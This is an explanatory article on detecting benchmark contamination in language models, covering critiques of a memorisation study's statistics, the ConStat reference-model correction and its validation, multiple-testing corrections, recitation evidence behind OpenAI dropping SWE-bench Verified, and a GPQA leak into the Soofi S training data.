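| o1-preview | 51% | 43% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% | 1 point |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 19% | 7% | 12 points |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 11% | 2% | 9 points |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Base | 9% | 9% | 0 points |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3-Base | 7% | 7% | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 7% | −1 point |

The paper's abstract doesn't match this table. In the abstract, Gulati and colleagues write that o1-preview scores 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the variations, a relative fall of 46.8%. That implies 22.3% on the variations, about half the 43% in the table. The 41.9% is also o1-preview's score on all 522 problems, only 100 of which have variations. On those 100, its score falls by 8 points, or 16% of the original score.

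The results section contains a third set of figures, with relative falls of 17% for o1-preview, 36% for GPT-4o and 37.5% for the 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's score fell from 33% to 24%, which is a relative fall of 27%. The 37.5% probably comes from dividing the 9-point fall by the lower score instead of the higher one. The same mistake would turn GPT-4o's 27% into 36%.

The abstract also describes the same downward trend in all the other models, but the table shows no drop for the three base models in its last rows and only a negligible one-point drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The abstract therefore overstates how large and how general the gaps are.

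Gulati and colleagues report 95% intervals based on the five trials, and treat a gap as significant if a model's two intervals don't overlap. Such intervals can be far too narrow. Suppose a model always solves 20 of the originals but never their variations, always solves 12 other variations but never their originals, and does equally well on both forms of the remaining 68. Every trial would then give a gap of exactly 8 points, and an interval based on repeated trials would have no width at all. But the gap rests on 32 problems that went one way or the other. The formula for paired results gives it a standard error of

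√(32 − 8² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 0.056

The margin of error is 11 points, and the true gap could be zero. Only a larger set of problems would reduce this margin.

The narrow intervals are adequate for describing how models do on these 100 problems, but not for supporting a claim about memorisation, because some of the variations may be harder than their originals for reasons unrelated to memory.

The average gap across all 21 models is about 4.5 points, and 18 of them did worse on the variations. Widespread leaks would produce this pattern, but so would variations that are slightly too hard. The gap grows from 1 point to 9 when Gemma-7B is instruction-tuned, and from 0 to 6 for Mistral-7B, but it shrinks from 4 to 1 in the DeepSeek-Math family. A leak in pretraining might be expected to produce a gap in the base models too, so the two increases could come from a leak during tuning. They could also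 come from tuning that revived answers memorised earlier, and with so few right answers, chance could explain all three changes.

### Correcting for difficulty with reference models

If the variants are too hard, they should be too hard for other models as well. Dekoninck and colleagues built ConStat on this idea. It compares a model with others that do equally well on the variants, instead of comparing the model's two scores directly.

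The evaluator scores a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a second set of questions, which can consist of variants or entirely new problems. Let F(x) be the share of reference models that score x or less on a given set. The correction is:

H(x) = F_original⁻¹(F_second(x))

In words, H takes a score on the second set, finds its rank among the reference models, and returns the original-benchmark score that has the same rank. The estimated effect of contamination is then:

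effect = score on the original − H(score on the second set)

In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the second set. Judging by the reference models, that corresponds to 37% on the original benchmark. The model scores 72% on the original, so the estimated effect is 35 points. The ordinary memorisation gap would be only 12 points (72 − 60), because the second set is much easier.

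With a limited number of reference models, H would move in jumps. ConStat therefore sorts the reference scores on each set, pairs them by rank, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. It also adds an imaginary model that guesses at random, to anchor the low end of the curve. It estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping over both the questions and the reference models. The result includes a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the model were clean.

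Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models and three kinds of second set, which test how far a high score carries over:

- Rephrased questions, written by GPT-4 Turbo, show whether the score depends on the exact wording.
- New questions of the same type, also by GPT-4 Turbo, show whether it depends on the particular questions.
- Another benchmark for the same skill shows whether it depends on the benchmark.

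### Testing the correction on known leaks

To validate the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark at a time, varying the learning rate, the number of passes and the mixture of data. They trained 70 copies and dropped nine whose loss rose suddenly at the end of training. That left 61 copies, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on rephrasings.

The difference between a copy's accuracy on the trained half and on the held-out half served as the true effect. ConStat's estimates from new questions correlated closely with it (r² = 0.94). With new questions, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 leaks, while the best rival detector found 70.5%. With rephrased questions, it detected 41 of the 46 copies trained on the originals. The table shows some of the GSM8K results in points.

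| Copy | True effect | Estimate from rephrased questions | Estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, standard training | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, one pass | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2, trained on rephrasings | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Phi-2, standard training | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, low learning rate | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Rephrased questions revealed only about half of the effect after standard training, and none of it when the leaked questions were also rephrased. The copy in the last row is the one that was not detected using new questions.

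For 17 of the 18 copies trained on GSM8K, the estimate from new questions was higher than the true effect. The excess averaged 3.6 points across all 18 copies. An error of that size hardly matters for an effect of 80 points, but the effects that Dekoninck and colleagues later found in released models were mostly between 3 and 8 points.

ConStat tests for false alarms only in simulations, with 1,000 runs for each of several scenarios with a clean model. When the original benchmark was easier than the second set, directly comparing the two scores often flagged the clean model, but ConStat's p-values stayed reliable. However, the simulated clean model was always equally good at both sets, relative to their difficulty. Real models have uneven strengths, and one that is better than its peers at the original benchmark would show an effect even without contamination. Drawing reference models at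 random measures the uncertainty in the curve, but not how far an individual clean model may lie from it.

### What it found in released models

Dekoninck and colleagues first tested each reference model against the others. With rephrased questions they found no contamination at all. With new questions they found five cases, after allowing for the number of tests:

| Model | Benchmark | Estimated effect | 95% lower bound |
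|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GSM8K | 8.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Llama-3-70B | ARC-Challenge | 7.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Llama-2-Instruct-70B | HellaSwag | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | HellaSwag | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3-70B | HellaSwag | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |

Meta had itself reported contamination on HellaSwag for the Llama 2 model, which independently supports the finding. Yi-34B showed effects of 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 6.5 on HellaSwag. Three models at the top of a public leaderboard showed effects of about 7 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that these three may have risen to the top, out of thousands of candidates, because their scores were inflated. Their definition counts this as contamination even if no test question leaked.

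Comparisons with a different benchmark gave much larger effects, including 39.5 points for Phi-2 on GSM8K. The comparison benchmark for Phi-2 was MathQA, a multiple-choice test that required an immediate answer. GSM8K lets a model write out its working first, as the small model Phi-2 was trained to do. The difference in format is therefore a more likely explanation than a leak, as Dekoninck and colleagues point out.

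ConStat measures contamination only relative to the reference models. If a leak has raised all their scores by 10 points, a model with the same advantage will look uncontaminated. Testing each reference model against the rest can expose one that stands out, but not a leak they all share. Mislabelled questions in the second set are less of a problem, because they lower every model's score. But a model may score unusually well on questions it wrote, so questions written by GPT-4 Turbo are unsuitable for testing it.

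The correction removes one major source of false alarms, the difference in difficulty. A positive result is still evidence that the score is inflated, but it doesn't show whether a leak, selection or specialised training caused the inflation.

### Testing many models at once

The more models an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that a clean one will show a gap by chance. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), for example, tested 12 models for contamination on *MATHCONSTRUCT*, their benchmark of 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, such as a matrix with zeros on its diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. They had GPT-4o rephrase the problems and compared the models' scores on the original and rephrased versions.

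Eleven of the 12 models did about equally well on both wordings. OpenAI's o1-mini did 4.0 points better on the original wording, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. On its own, that gap would be statistically significant. But if 12 clean models each have a 5% chance of a significant result, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 5% ÷ 12, or about 0.4%. The margin for o1-mini then widens to about 5.2 points, and the gap is no longer significant. Balunović and colleagues conclude that contamination is minimal, but allow that o1-mini may do slightly worse in practice than on the benchmark. The correction makes small leaks harder to detect, so the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove that o1-mini is uncontaminated.

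The same researchers also show that changing the numbers in a problem can easily change its difficulty. They made 24 versions of each of ten problems, ranging from trivially small to impractically large. Google's Flash-Thinking model solved nearly all of the smallest versions and far fewer of the largest, which require longer answers and more arithmetic. If an evaluator used a small version as the original and a large one as the variant, the model would show a big gap even if it had memorised nothing.

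### Evidence from recitation and training data

Some evidence of a leak doesn't depend on how difficult the variants are. If a model can recite details of a test that it could hardly have guessed, it must have seen them.

OpenAI relied on such evidence in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. To find out what other models remembered, it had GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Because GPT-5 could see the official fix and might have revealed it, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.

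Recitation shows that a model has seen a task, but not how much this raised its score. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite, but it does report that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. These tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about the same as the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

Faults in the benchmark, OpenAI's other reason for dropping it, made the tasks almost impossible. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that the o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Such faults give an advantage to a model that has seen the official fix,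 as in the "edit_only" task.

The strongest evidence comes from searching the training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Another case, discovered in July 2026, involved Soofi S, an open German-English model with 30 billion weights. Its developers had published a training dataset that was supposed to contain paraphrases of the official practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Soon after the release, readers of the dataset found paraphrased questions from GPQA, an expert-written science test, in both English and German.

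In a revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers confirmed the leak and explained how it happened. GPQA contains only test questions, but its publishers distribute them under the label "train". The developers' software selected training data by label, so it included the whole test. The same mistake added three other benchmarks to the training data, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

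The leak had not been apparent from the scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, accuracy rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the last phase of training, with no jump when the leaked questions were added. This gain of 11.1 points looked normal because the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and technology part of MMLU over the same phase. Nobody knows how much of the GPQA-Diamond gain came from the leak, because the developers did not train a counterpart without the leaked questions. They removed the GPQA results from the report and recalculated the averages for every model without them.

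A test with rephrased variants might well have missed this leak too, because the model had trained on rephrasings. The developers now check each dataset against a list of approved practice sets, which should prevent the same mistake. They also screen the final training data for runs of words that match the test questions, but this would probably have missed most of the leaked GPQA items because they were paraphrases and translations.
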